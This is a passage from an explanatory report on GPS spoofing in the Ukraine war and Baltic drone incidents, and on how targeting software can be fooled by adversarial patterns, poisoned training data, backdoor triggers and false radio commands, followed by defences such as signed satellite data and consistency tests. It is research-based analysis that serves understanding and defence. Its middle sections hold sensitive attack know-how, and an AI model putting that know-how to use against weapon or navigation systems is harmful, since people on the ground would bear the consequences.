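None of these accounts identifies a launch site that a returning drone hit. Ukrainian officials and the ISW describe drones crossing back into Russia, which is a much weaker claim because the drones could have come down anywhere in the country. Ukraine would have good reason to publicise a hit on a launcher, so its silence is evidence against one. Silence from Russia or Belarus is weaker evidence. When a drone crashed in the Belarusian town of Kalinkavichy in October 2024, the authorities detained the owner of the house whose camera had filmed it, according to Hajun.

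### Lima

Ukraine's best-known system by late 2026 was Lima, made by the company Cascade Systems and operated by a military unit called Night Watch. Il Post's *Il sistema ucraino che fa credere a droni e missili russi* (2026), which draws on a New York Times report from November, describes a network of antennas around Kyiv that the military switches on during attacks. Phones in the city then often show their location as Lima, Peru, more than 12,000 km away.

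Night Watch chose Peru as the false location partly as a joke and partly so that others could recognise its work. Trench Art's *Ukrainians Built a Jammer That Tells Russian Drones They're In Peru* recounts that Night Watch had to defend Reni, a port on the Danube, and prove that its own equipment was doing so. Anyone in Kyiv with a phone can confirm that the signal is being broadcast, which is more than outsiders can confirm about most electronic weapons, but the phone does not show how a drone responded.

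A false position in Peru is also poorly suited to steering a drone, because a drone with inertial sensors should reject so large a jump, and the signal then has the same effect as jamming. Smaller errors work better for steering. Night Watch's commander, who uses the name Alchemist, said in Kyiv Post's *Kyiv Bets on Low-Cost EW 'Lima' to Spoof Russian Drones* that the system can shift coordinates by several kilometres and make missiles fall in fields. This doesn't require precise steering, because open land surrounds most Ukrainian cities and a large miss in almost any direction may end in a field.

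*Ukrainian electronic warfare system Lima has downed 26 Kinzhal missiles* (Hubina, 2026) reports Cascade's claim that in the first three months of 2026 Lima brought down 26 Kinzhals, which are fast ballistic missiles launched from aircraft, and diverted 33 cruise missiles and more than 10,000 drones. Night Watch claimed to have stopped 58 of the 59 Kinzhals fired at places it protects. The head of electronic warfare for Ukraine's land forces endorsed that figure, but he is not an independent source. Il Post notes that international media have not verified the successes, and RNTF's *This Defense Makes Drones (and GPS) Think They’re in Peru* (2026) warns that governments at war sometimes spread misinformation about navigation.

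One missile did leave physical evidence. According to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine may have solved its Russian Kinzhal missile problem*, the Air Force had listed a Kinzhal fired on the night of 28 March 2026 as "locationally lost", but Night Watch later found the crash site in an empty field and supplied a video. A missile listed as lost can evidently be one that electronic warfare diverted, though a malfunction might also explain this crash. Even if Lima did divert the missile, spoofing may not have been the cause, because Lima also uses jamming and cyber interference.

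Diverting a weapon also leaves its warhead intact. Pryamiy's *Ukraine increasingly uses Lima electronic warfare systems to shoot down Russian missiles* acknowledges that redirected weapons can cause damage where they fall, and that debris from a weapon destroyed in the air is usually less dangerous than a whole one. Diverting a missile from a power station therefore helps only if the missile lands in an emptier area.

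### Ukrainian drones in the Baltic states and Finland

In March 2026 Ukraine was attacking Primorsk and Ust-Luga, two Russian oil ports on the Gulf of Finland. On 23 March a Ukrainian drone crashed near a lake in southern Lithuania. Two days later, others crashed in a Latvian village and into the chimney of the Auvere power plant in Estonia. *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (2026), an analysis by the Warsaw research institute OSW, gives Russian electronic warfare as the likely cause in all three countries.

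Estonian officials did not commit to a cause. The prosecutor general said that, on the information available, nobody had aimed the drone at Estonia. The commander of the defence forces, Andrus Merilo, said in ERR News' *EDF commander* that Russian countermeasures, such as air defences and GPS interference, might have made the drones veer. In RBC-Ukraine's *Estonia names those responsible for drone incident and refutes Russia’s propaganda* (2026), a defence ministry adviser, Liisa Tagel, said the drones "either strayed off course or were diverted" and left the details to a criminal investigation.

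On 29 March two drones came down near Kouvola in south-eastern Finland. Ukraine apologised, and its foreign ministry spokesman, Heorhii Tykhyi, said in Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Blames Russian Electronic Warfare for Drones Crashing in Finland* that Ukraine had directed no drones toward Finland and that Russian electronic warfare was the most likely cause. Finland's prime minister, Petteri Orpo, also suggested Russian jamming, according to the German broadcaster DW.

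The Finns took time to establish what had crashed, even after recovering the wreckage. The Air Force first identified one aircraft as an AN196, a Ukrainian attack drone, and police reported an unexploded warhead (Inayatullah, 2026, *Finnish police say stray Ukrainian drone carried warhead*). Militarnyi's *Finland Identifies Downed Ukrainian Drones in March as Chaika Decoy Drones* reports that investigators later concluded they were cheap decoys with only a few kilograms of explosive. If the identification of a recovered drone can change, early statements about why it went off course deserve even more caution.

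The incidents became more serious in May. Livingstone reports that a drone exploded at a Latvian oil depot on 7 May, and that an alert on 20 May closed the airport in Vilnius and sent members of parliament to shelters. On 19 May a Romanian F-16 shot down a drone over Estonia. The Estonian Defence Forces' *Romanian fighter jet downed a UAV in Estonian airspace* (2026) says the drone was probably Ukrainian and that Russia was using spoofing and jamming at the time. On 18 October another drone crashed in northern Lithuania and damaged a moving car, but the person inside was unhurt.

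Russian drones have strayed into Lithuania too. On the night of 15 September, NATO jets shot one down, the first drone destroyed over the country. The drone, a Russian Gerbera, carried an explosive device. According to Meduza's *Ukrainian electronic warfare apparently knocked a Russian attack drone off course* (2026), President Gitanas Nausėda said preliminary information suggested that Russia had launched it at Ukraine and that Ukrainian electronic warfare had thrown it off course.

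### Steering or drift

Lithuania and Ukraine have accused Russia of deliberately diverting drones into NATO territory. Militarnyi's *Russian Electronic Warfare Units in Kaliningrad Are Redirecting Ukrainian Drones Toward Finland* reports that Ukraine has intelligence confirming this, and that its foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said Russia then uses the incidents for propaganda. Ukraine has not made the intelligence public. Sybiha's ministry was more cautious after the crash in October. It said that Russian systems "may" have redirected the drone and offered to share information with Lithuania, according to Daily Baltic's *Ukraine apologises after drone crashes in Lithuania* (2026).

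Russia has frequently denied accusations of electronic interference in Europe, and it accuses Ukraine of using NATO airspace as cover for attacks. *Baltic nations briefly issue drone alerts as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026) reports this accusation alongside Ukraine's explanation that Russian jamming sends Ukrainian drones astray. The NATO states blame Russia more broadly, for starting the war, a view a government can hold without believing that anyone steered a particular drone.

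In Reuters' *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says* (2026), Darius Kuliesius, deputy head of Lithuania's communications regulator, said Russia had increased the number of spoofing antennas in Kaliningrad, its territory between Lithuania and Poland, from 3 in early 2025 to 36. He said the antennas had a range of 450 km but did not explain how this was measured.

The curve of the Earth limits how far a signal from a transmitter near the ground can reach. An aircraft can receive it at a distance in kilometres of up to about 4.1 times the square root of the aircraft's height in metres. To receive it 450 km away, an aircraft must fly at about 12,000 metres, where airliners cruise. At 2,000 metres the limit is around 180 km. The regulator's figure may therefore be right for airliners but overstate the effect on drones. Kouvola is about 700 km from Kaliningrad, so transmitters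 in Kaliningrad could not have reached the drones where they crashed. They could at most have pushed the drones off course earlier, though Russia may have been using other transmitters closer by.

Drift after jamming could also explain some of the crashes. With the same accelerometer error as the imaginary munition in the earlier sections, a drone flying on inertial sensors alone would be off by 40 km after about 9,000 seconds, or 450 km of flight. Ust-Luga is more than 800 km from Ukraine and about 40 km from the Auvere power plant in Estonia. A drone bound for Ust-Luga that lost satellite navigation halfway could have hit the plant's chimney without receiving any false signals.

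Spoofing might also be deliberate without being aimed at NATO. Livingstone writes that the interference around Lithuania surges whenever Ukrainian drones fly toward Russian targets. One would expect this whether Russia wanted to steer the drones over the border or only wanted to protect its ports and did not care where they went. Ukrainian signals apparently sent the armed Gerbera into Lithuania, but nobody has accused Ukraine of aiming it there. In most of the other cases, the public evidence against Russia is likewise that a drone ended up in the wrong country on a night of heavy interference.

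The flight on 11 November shows how hard it is to tell from a drone's path whether it was sent astray or flown there deliberately. According to Daily Baltic's *NATO jets fail twice to shoot down drone over Lithuania* (2026), a drone flew from Belarus into Lithuania, briefly entered Poland, then crossed Lithuania again and went on to Latvia. A military official thought interference during a Ukrainian attack on Russia might have disrupted it, but nobody knew what type of drone it was. It passed near Kaunas, a city of about 300,000 people, without attacking anything, so it does not look like a weapon under precise control. But a wandering drone would have served just as well if the purpose was only to alarm Lithuanians.

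Recordings of the false signals and data from a recovered receiver could show whether a drone had accepted a false position, but they would provide little evidence of what the people transmitting intended. Investigators in Estonia and Finland have examined wreckage, but neither country has officially established that anyone deliberately steered the drones. There was even less evidence in the newest case, in which a drone briefly entered Latvia on 27 November. Cole (2026) reports in *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets* that the military could not say where the drone came from or whether anything had destroyed it.

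### Phones, buses and airliners

False signals reach every receiver in range, most of which belong to civilians. In The Record's *Ukrainian military's anti-drone GPS spoofing spills into civilians' phones*, a man in Kyiv says he was more than an hour late for a workout in November 2024 because his phone had switched to another time zone. Other Ukrainians overslept or missed calls when their phones showed them in Moscow, Kursk or Belgorod. The General Staff advised people to turn off automatic time settings.

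Two years later, Lima caused larger problems because it sometimes stayed on for much of the day during attacks on Kyiv. Il Post describes taxi apps that routed trips across Kyiv through South America, and cars whose software miscalculated speed and fuel use. Ukrainians turned the system's name into a verb for being misled by GPS, and many went back to paper maps.

In Lithuania, Kuliesius said interference near Kaliningrad had degraded mobile phone networks. When the interference peaked, online bus timetables in the port of Klaipėda, which rely on GPS tracking, stopped working. Ships have also lost their GPS positions. The crew of a cargo vessel sailing from Gdańsk in August 2026 reported about 24 hours without GPS, according to Militarnyi's *From the Baltic to the Black Sea* (2026).

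Aircraft raise the greatest safety concern, although airliners and major airports have other means of navigation. Two flights from Helsinki to the Estonian city of Tartu turned back in 2024 after losing GPS. The clearest official finding on the interference has since come from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. In June 2025 its council, using data from six countries, judged Russia's actions inconsistent with the Chicago Convention, the treaty on civil aviation. In October its assembly condemned Russia for jamming and spoofing from Russian territory, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of Transport and Communications' *ICAO condemns Russia for GNSS interference, undermining global aviation safety* (2025). The finding covers the source of the signals and the danger to aviation. It predates the drone crashes of 2026 and does not address where Russia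 meant any drone to go.

### The cases compared

The ratings in the last column are judgements about the public evidence and could change if governments release flight data or recordings.

| Case | What was observed | What was inferred | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaheds in Ukraine, early 2024 | Undamaged drones on the ground; 7 missing on 3 February | Pokrova misled them | Moderate for electronic warfare, weaker for spoofing in particular |
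| "Lost" drones, autumn 2024 | Up to 51% of an attack missing | Spoofing diverted them | Weak as a count of spoofed drones, because it includes decoys, faults and jamming |
| Shaheds in Belarus, November 2024 | 151 entries, counted by Hajun | Ukrainian spoofing pushed them sideways | Strong that drones entered, moderate that spoofing was the main cause |
| Return to a launcher | Drones crossing back into Russia | Ukraine can send drones back where they came from | No confirmed strike on a launch site |
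| Lima, 2026 | Phones showing Peru; a Kinzhal in a field | Lima diverted thousands of weapons | Strong that Ukraine transmits false positions, weak for the totals |
| Auvere, March 2026 | A Ukrainian drone hit a chimney | Russian interference caused it | Moderate for interference, weak for deliberate steering |
| Kouvola, March 2026 | Two Ukrainian drones crashed | Russian interference caused it | Moderate for interference, weak for steering from Kaliningrad |
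| Gerbera in Lithuania, September 2026 | An armed Russian drone, shot down | Ukrainian electronic warfare diverted it | Strong for the drone's identity, preliminary for the cause |
| Lithuania, 11 November 2026 | A drone of unknown type wandered across borders | Interference disrupted it | Weak |
| Aviation in the Baltic region | Interference data from six countries | The signals came from Russia | Strong for the source, silent on any plan to steer drones |

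## False targets, corrupted training data and false commands

The weapons that went astray over Ukraine and the Baltic probably could not determine their position correctly. A munition with an accurate position can still strike the wrong object if its software misidentifies that object as the target. An adversary can try to cause this error during the flight, by altering what the camera records, or before launch, by corrupting the examples used to train the software. An adversary who can send the weapon commands does not need to cause a recognition error.

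### How a classifier scores an image

A classifier is a program that labels images. In the simplest kind, it reduces an image to numbers called features, multiplies each one by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Training adjusts the weights until the scores agree with the labels people have given a large set of example images. A detector also locates objects in the image. It gives each possible object a confidence between 0 and 1 and reports only those above a threshold, often 0.5.

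Suppose the imaginary munition from the earlier sections uses just two features, each between 0 and 1. One measures how angular an object's outline is (*a*), and the other how closely its colour matches military paint (*c*). The score is

3*a* + 4*c* − 4,

and the software labels anything with a positive score "armoured vehicle" and everything else "other". A vehicle with *a* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.7 scores 1.8 + 2.8 − 4 = 0.6, so it counts as armoured.

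Now someone alters the vehicle's appearance slightly, which lowers *a* by 0.09 and *c* by 0.12. The score becomes 1.53 + 2.32 − 4 = −0.15, and the label changes to "other". The effect depends on the direction of the change as well as its size. Raising *a* by 0.12 and lowering *c* by 0.09 is an equally large change but leaves the score at 0.6.

If *x* is the original input and *d* is a small change, *x* + *d* is an adversarial example when the classifier gives it a different label from *x*. "Small" usually means that a person would still recognise the original object. An attack is untargeted if the adversary will accept any wrong label, and targeted if the adversary wants a particular one.

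The same method can create a false target. A tractor with *a* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.5 scores −0.5. Raising *a* by 0.09 and *c* by 0.12 lifts the score to 0.25, so the software labels the tractor an armoured vehicle.

A real image gives an adversary many more values to change than two features do. If 10,000 pixels each have a weight of 0.01, and each shifts by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score, every pixel contributes only 0.0001 but the total falls by 1. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.01. A classifier can therefore tolerate ordinary noise well and still fail against a calculated change.

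Modern classifiers pass an image through many layers, so their scores are not simple sums, but anyone with a copy of the model can calculate which changes would lower a score. An adversary without a copy can train a substitute and hope that whatever fools it also fools the original. A 2022 RAND study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, measured how much secrecy helps. Their small image classifier was right 73% of the time on clean pictures. Its accuracy fell to 8% when the attacker had a copy of the model and to 18% when the attacker had neither the model nor its training data. Secrecy gave little protection, but the attacker in this experiment could alter every pixel. An adversary on the ground can alter only objects and must rely on the camera to capture the changes accurately.

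### Stickers on a stop sign

The best-known test on a real object is the stop-sign experiment that UNIDIR's 2019 primer used as an example. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a stop sign in a pattern meant to pass for graffiti. As they intended, a classifier read the sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign. It did so in every picture taken from fixed positions 1.5 to 12 metres away, and in 84.8% of the video frames sampled from a car approaching at up to 20 mph.

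The conditions favoured the attack. The researchers had built the classifier themselves and knew all its weights. They also cropped each picture to the sign by hand, and the attack's success rate fell to about 70% when they used a rougher automatic crop. A car has to find a sign before it can classify it, and *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that altered signs did not fool the detectors then in use. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of their method did fool them.

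In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) later tested published methods of hiding traffic signs from four popular production car models. Of 30 combinations of sign, method and car, 28 had no effect, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6%.

One likely reason is that the cars' software stores each sign it detects until the car has driven past. An attack that hides a sign therefore has to work on every check, whereas a fake sign has to work only once. If the software makes ten independent checks, an alteration that hides the sign on 90% of checks will hide it on all ten only 35% of the time. A fake that works on 10% of checks will be accepted at least once in 65% of approaches. Road tests of fakes fit this pattern. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic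 Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that fake signs fooled commercial systems in 97% of runs, with ten runs in each scenario on a sunny afternoon.

If a munition searches an area and dives at the first match to its target profile, a single false match would be enough to start an attack, while a hidden target might reappear on the next pass. The munition would be harder to fool this way if its software waited for several matches in a row or if an operator had to approve the target.

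### Tests from the air

Printed patterns are harder to use against a detector looking down from an aircraft than against one looking at a road sign, because objects appear smaller and the adversary cannot control the viewing angle. Four teams have tested such patterns in roughly these conditions. Zhang and colleagues drove a Jeep around a remote desert property and filmed it from a drone. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports results for three real cars. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) used cars on a street to compare an ordinary detector with one they had trained to resist the patterns. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) photographed die-cast model vehicles from distances that represented real altitudes.

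| Test | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2022 | Up to about 120 m | Patterns disturbed detection below about 30 m and stopped working above that |
| Woo and Lee, 2026 | About 40 m and 60 m | Average detector score fell to between 20% and 75% of normal |
| Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026 | Fixed camera above a street | Average confidence fell from 0.83 to 0.01 in the ordinary detector; the resistant one still had 0.75 |
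| Shrestha and colleagues, 2026 | Equivalent of 21 to 49 m | No success in 21 attempts |

These results measure different things, because a score that falls to 20% of normal is not a success rate of 80%. If a detector normally gives a car a confidence of 0.9, a drop to 75% of that leaves 0.68, and the detector still reports the car. A drop to 20% leaves 0.18, and the detector no longer reports it. Woo and Lee's range therefore covers both complete failures and complete successes.

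There is also less independent evidence than the table suggests. Woo and Lee's table of outdoor results cites a 2022 experiment by Du and colleagues, so the measurements may be older than the paper. Wang, Lau and colleagues follow the same experiment's set-up. Both teams attacked YOLOv3, a detector already several years old.

Part of the effect comes from covering some of the car. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, a random pattern on the roof lowered the detector's score by 29%, compared with 73% for a calculated one. Shrestha and colleagues found in simulation that between half and nine tenths of the apparent success against detectors came from having an object on the roof, whatever its pattern. Without a plain or random pattern for comparison, a test can greatly overstate how effective the calculated pattern is.

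The pattern may still sometimes work outside a simulation, despite the 21 failures. Shrestha and colleagues calculate that the true success rate could be as high as 13.3%, which is above the 12.1% their simulation predicted. At a 12.1% success rate, 21 failures in a row would happen about 7% of the time. The team also saw one success at closer range, but excluded it because they hadn't simulated distances that short.

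Distance explains much of the disagreement between the tests. If each pixel spans 5 cm of ground, a pattern 1 metre wide is 20 pixels across, but from twice as far away with the same camera it is only 10. As the pattern shrinks in the image, the fine detail calculated to fool the software blurs together. In simulations by Shrestha and colleagues, a pattern aimed at software that labels every pixel succeeded 69% of the time from 19 to 30 metres, but only 4% of the time from 50 to 63 metres.

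The imaginary munition flies at 50 metres per second, so it is within 60 metres of its target for only the last 1.2 seconds. It would have to choose the target well before that. A zoom lens would show the pattern in more detail from farther away, but none of these experiments tested one on a fast-moving aircraft. They therefore provide little evidence about what happens when a munition picks its target.

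### What RAND's study settles

Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of three detectors. When they inserted the patterns digitally, detection fell almost to zero, but in the desert the patterns had any effect only under much more favourable conditions. They concluded that hiding from high-altitude surveillance might take patterns the size of football fields, which would be useless for a moving vehicle.

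They also calculated that a pattern that worked in 99% of video frames would still fail about once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames per second. A tracking program could follow a vehicle using only the frames in which the pattern failed. The calculation assumes that failures are independent, but successive frames show nearly the same view, so real failures probably come in clusters. The argument is stronger for a surveillance drone that watches a road for hours than for a munition on its final approach.

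The more recent results weaken RAND's 30-metre limit, since some patterns had an effect at 40 and 60 metres. But they are consistent with its broader point that what works on a computer often doesn't work outdoors. In Woo and Lee's results, the arrangement of patterns that did best digitally was not the one that did best on real cars.

Zhang and colleagues examined only ways to hide objects and left decoys and other false targets for later work, a more important gap for a weapon that might attack its own side. The three more recent aerial tests also tried to hide vehicles. Hiding an enemy vehicle might make a munition miss, or keep it searching until it finds something else. To turn it on friendly troops by this method, an attacker would have to make a friendly object look like a target, and none of the four teams tested that from the air. The evidence that faking an object is easier than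 hiding one comes from work on cars and road signs.

Software can also misidentify vehicles without any adversary. One of RAND's detectors often mistook the Jeep for a building even with no pattern on it, in a desert unlike the towns in its training images. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, warn, without testing it, that a targeting model trained in forests could make similar errors in a desert, with friendly fire among the possible results. A strike on the wrong vehicle would therefore be weak evidence of an attack on the software.

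Public evidence from the battlefield is missing. DARPA, the US military's research agency, says in *SABER* that attacks of this kind "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and that the risks to AI systems on the battlefield remain largely unknown, partly because militaries have little ability to test systems already in use. The SABER programme is meant to create a team that attacks such systems to find their weaknesses. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the team will have to deal with a ground vehicle and a drone, each with more than one kind of sensor. That is closer to a real weapon than a single camera and an old detector.

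### Corrupting the examples before launch

Data poisoning changes what the software learns, so an attacker does not need to alter anything on the battlefield. For example, a simple program might separate friendly from enemy vehicles by one feature, measured from 0 to 10. If it learns from ten friendly vehicles that average 2 and ten enemy vehicles that average 8, it puts the boundary halfway between the averages, at 5.

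Suppose someone relabels four of the friendly vehicles, which also average 2, as enemy. The friendly average stays at 2, but the enemy average falls to (10 × 8 + 4 × 2) / 14, or about 6.3, so the boundary moves to about 4.1. The program now classifies a friendly vehicle that measures 4.5 as an enemy, although it would have classified it correctly with the old boundary. This error occurs even though the camera works perfectly and nobody has touched the vehicle.

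Changing labels this crudely is risky for the adversary. *AutoDetect* (2025), which studies poisoning of military object detectors, points out that thorough testing would reveal a model that fails completely on one class of object. A backdoor is harder to notice. The adversary adds a mark, called a trigger, to some training images and gives those images a false label. The model learns to connect the trigger with that label but may still perform well on ordinary test images.

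Backdoors in detectors are less reliable than this description suggests. *BadDet+* (2026) found that existing attacks still failed in some cases even after the researchers greatly increased the share of poisoned images. It also cites earlier work in which models trained with computer-drawn triggers responded less well to physical ones. The stronger method in *BadDet+* alters the training procedure, so an adversary would need access to more than the data. As with printed patterns, a backdoor that works in computer tests may not work when the detector is on a moving aircraft.

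In principle, poisoned training data could make a weapon attack its own side, and in one respect more easily than a printed pattern could. A model trained to classify a type of friendly vehicle as an enemy will do so wherever it detects one, without any action by the adversary at that moment. A backdoor works only when its trigger is in view, so the trigger must somehow be on or near friendly forces. In both cases, the friendly forces must still be in view of the weapon's sensors.

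Stored target data differs from training data because the software doesn't learn from it. An adversary who replaces the coordinates before launch can send the munition to any point within its range, without calculating an offset or transmitting anything. The adversary needs access to the file, though, and a crew that compares the loaded coordinates with its orders could catch the change.

### False commands

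A weapon that accepts commands by radio in flight can also be attacked through that link. Unless it authenticates commands by checking who sent them, anyone who knows the right format can issue them, just as anyone can imitate a civil GPS signal.

Encryption stops outsiders from reading a message, but it does not necessarily prove who sent it or that nobody has changed it on the way. To check both, the two ends of the link can share a secret key. The sender uses the key to calculate a short code from each message and attaches the code. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the two codes differ. An adversary without the key has to guess the code, and the chance of guessing a 64-bit code correctly is about one in 18 quintillion.

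An adversary could record a genuine message and resend it with its correct code, so each message also needs a number or time that lets the receiver refuse old ones. These protections fail if the adversary steals the key or takes over the operator's control station, because the false order then carries a correct code.

The damage a false command can do depends on which commands the weapon accepts. A false order to abort would only waste the munition. A false order with new coordinates could send it to any point it has the fuel to reach, including its own launcher. Unlike someone falsifying the munition's position, the adversary would not have to know the original target, because the new order replaces it. A munition with no link, or one that accepts only an abort command after launch, cannot be redirected this way. None of the cases from Ukraine and the Baltic in the previous section documents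 a false command of this kind.

### Choosing an object or moving the search

Misrecognition can only direct a weapon at objects its sensors can detect. If a munition is circling 100 km from its launcher, no error in its classifier will make it attack the launcher, however badly someone has corrupted the model. The danger to friendly forces is greatest where the two sides are close together, because the search area may contain both friendly and enemy vehicles.

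As the offset calculation showed, a false position can move the munition's search area. The area is 4 km across and centred 100 km east of the launcher, so it extends from 98 to 102 km, and friendly vehicles at 97 km are 1 km outside it. An adversarial pattern on those vehicles has no effect as long as the munition's position estimate is correct and it searches only within that area.

Suppose a false signal shifts the munition's calculated position 1.5 km east. The circle it actually searches then shifts 1.5 km west, to between 96.5 and 100.5 km, and includes the friendly vehicles. If they match the target profile, perhaps because both sides use the same model, the munition may attack them without any error in recognition. If they don't match, the adversary would need a second deception to make them look like targets.

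The distinction is less clear for a munition that navigates by comparing the ground with stored images. Its camera helps establish its position, so a recognition error could also move the search area. Published tests mostly examine one kind of deception at a time. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the SABER programme, said in a DARPA article that nobody has fully explored how an adversary could combine different attacks to cause real harm on the battlefield.

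Combined or indirect failures would also be hard to investigate. In the example with the shifted search area, someone reviewing the video would see the munition correctly identify an armoured vehicle, but the video alone might not show that the vehicle was 1 km outside the area the crew had chosen.

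## How a weapon can check its inputs, and what it should do in doubt

When a false signal shifted the imaginary munition's search area, its camera and recognition software still worked correctly. Only a separate check of the munition's position could have revealed the error. A weapon can make this check by requiring proof that a signal is genuine or by comparing the signal with another source, but it then depends on that proof or source.

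### Signed satellite data

A receiver accepts false civil GPS signals because nothing in the real ones proves who sent them. To provide such proof, Europe's Galileo satellites now send a short code with their navigation data and only later release the key that produced it. The receiver can then check the code, which a forger could not have calculated before the key was released. This works only if the receiver's own clock is roughly right.

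*Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)*, a page from the EU's space agency (EUSPA), describes Galileo as the first satellite navigation system to offer civilians worldwide protection against spoofing. The service is free and has been operational since July 2025. EUSPA's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) dates the service's first blueprints to 2013, a year after the Texas team reported that a similar proposal for GPS had no dedicated funding. Galileo is due to broadcast authentication for GPS navigation data as well.

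The code proves that the message is genuine, including the satellite's orbit data, but not when the signal arrived, which the receiver also needs to calculate its position. EUSPA plans another service to protect the distance measurements. Neither service can help a receiver when jamming blocks the satellite signals.

Authentication also makes the weapon depend on whoever runs the satellites and holds the keys. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) limits the service to purposes that do not affect the safety of human life, unless certified systems complement it. Those terms exclude guiding a warhead by this service alone.

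### Antennas that judge direction

Real satellite signals arrive from many parts of the sky, while a single transmitter on the ground sends all its false signals from one direction, usually near the horizon. An antenna with several elements can use this difference to suppress the false signals. If two elements are half a wavelength apart and the receiver adds their outputs, a signal from directly overhead reaches both at the same moment and doubles. A signal travelling along the line between them reaches the second element half a cycle late, so the two outputs cancel.

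Real arrays can cancel signals from selected directions by adjusting how they combine the signals from their elements. In principle, an array with N elements can cancel up to N − 1 directions. This works against both jamming and spoofing, but the receiver also loses any real satellite in a cancelled direction.

Russia has relied heavily on such antennas. *From Shahed to Geran*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how Russian factories repeatedly added elements to the Geran's antenna between 2023 and 2025 as Ukrainian electronic warfare improved. It is hard to tell how much this helped. Ukraine's monthly interception rate rose from 77% in February 2024 to 97% in May, and an apparent Russian technical report blamed a flaw in one antenna design. But CSIS could not establish that Gerans were carrying that design, and the interception rate also includes drones that guns and missiles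 brought down.

Multi-element antennas are also expensive for an aircraft that flies once. *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025) proposes a cheaper check, which searches an ordinary receiver's signal-strength readings for patterns that real satellites would not produce from their positions in the sky. The check can raise an alarm but, unlike a multi-element antenna, cannot block the false signal.

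### Sensors that need no satellites

False radio signals do not affect inertial sensors directly, but navigation software normally uses satellite positions to correct them, so false positions lead to false corrections. *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* warns that an aircraft's inertial system accumulates errors when it receives false positions. A munition therefore needs an inertial estimate that recent satellite data has not altered, at least until it has checked that data.

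A magnetometer measures the Earth's magnetic field and works as an electronic compass. It corrects the heading that an aircraft's inertial system gets from its gyroscopes, which slowly drift. If the imaginary munition's gyroscope drifts by one degree every 1,000 seconds, then after 2,000 seconds the heading is wrong by two degrees and the munition is about 1.7 km to one side of its route. A compass with a constant error of half a degree would reduce this to about 0.9 km. On a flight twice as long, the munition would be 7 km off its route with the gyroscope alone and 1.7 km off with the compass.

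A compass gives direction but not distance, so it cannot show whether a munition has flown 60 km or 61. Nearby metal and the munition's own electric currents can also disturb it. To find its position from the magnetic field, the munition would have to rely on a detailed map of how the field varies from place to place.

A camera can supply a position if the software finds the place where its view best fits the stored images of the ground. As a much simplified example, take a strip of ground in which each 10-metre cell is light (1) or dark (0):

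stored strip: 0 1 0 0 1 0 1 1

camera view: 1 0 1 1

The view matches the stored strip in all four cells if it starts at the fifth cell, and in three if it starts at the second, so the software chooses the fifth. If someone builds a dark-roofed shed on the third cell in view, the camera records 1 0 0 1. The best match is then at the second cell, and the calculated position is wrong by 30 metres. Over open water every cell looks the same, so every position fits equally well.

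Real systems compare thousands of pixels, so one shed would not fool them, but they also depend on clear, distinctive and up-to-date views. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Geran-5 K5-K and Russia's Bet on Susanin Jamming-Resistant Navigation*, lists fog, darkness, camouflage and changes to the landscape among the things that can degrade image matching. Aircraft use inertial navigation between usable landmarks. Some also use satellite data to narrow their map search, so the camera is not a fully independent check on the satellites.

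### The consistency test

Once a weapon has two estimates of its position, its software has to decide how much disagreement to tolerate. A navigation filter, such as the Kalman filter in the Texas helicopter, first predicts where the aircraft should be and then compares the prediction with the next measured position. If the gap between them is *r* and the expected error of that gap is *s*, the score is

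*r*² / *s*².

The expected error, *s*, is a standard deviation, so *s*² is the expected variance. If nothing is wrong and errors follow a normal distribution, 1% of scores will exceed 6.63, so a designer who accepts false alarms on 1% of genuine readings sets the threshold at that value.

Suppose the expected error is 10 metres, which makes the variance 100. A gap of 30 metres scores 900 / 100 = 9, and the filter rejects the reading. A gap of 15 metres scores 225 / 100 = 2.25, and the filter accepts it. (This is the test for one coordinate. A filter that tests three at once uses a table of variances instead of a single one, and the 1% threshold rises to 11.34.)

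The expected error matters as much as the threshold. If the software expects the 720-metre inertial error from the earlier example, a jump of 70 km scores about 9,450, but an offset of 500 metres scores 0.48 and passes.

### False alarms and missed deception

A lower threshold catches more false readings but also rejects more genuine ones. The table shows this trade-off for an expected error of 10 metres and one reading per second during a 2,000-second flight. The last column is for a false signal that shifts the reading by 30 metres. Ordinary error can offset part of that shift, so the measured gap is sometimes small enough to pass.

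| False-alarm rate | Threshold | Gap at which rejection begins | Expected false alarms per flight | Chance of accepting the false reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.84 | 20 m | 100 | 15% |
| 1% | 6.63 | 26 m | 20 | 34% |
| 0.1% | 10.83 | 33 m | 2 | 61% |

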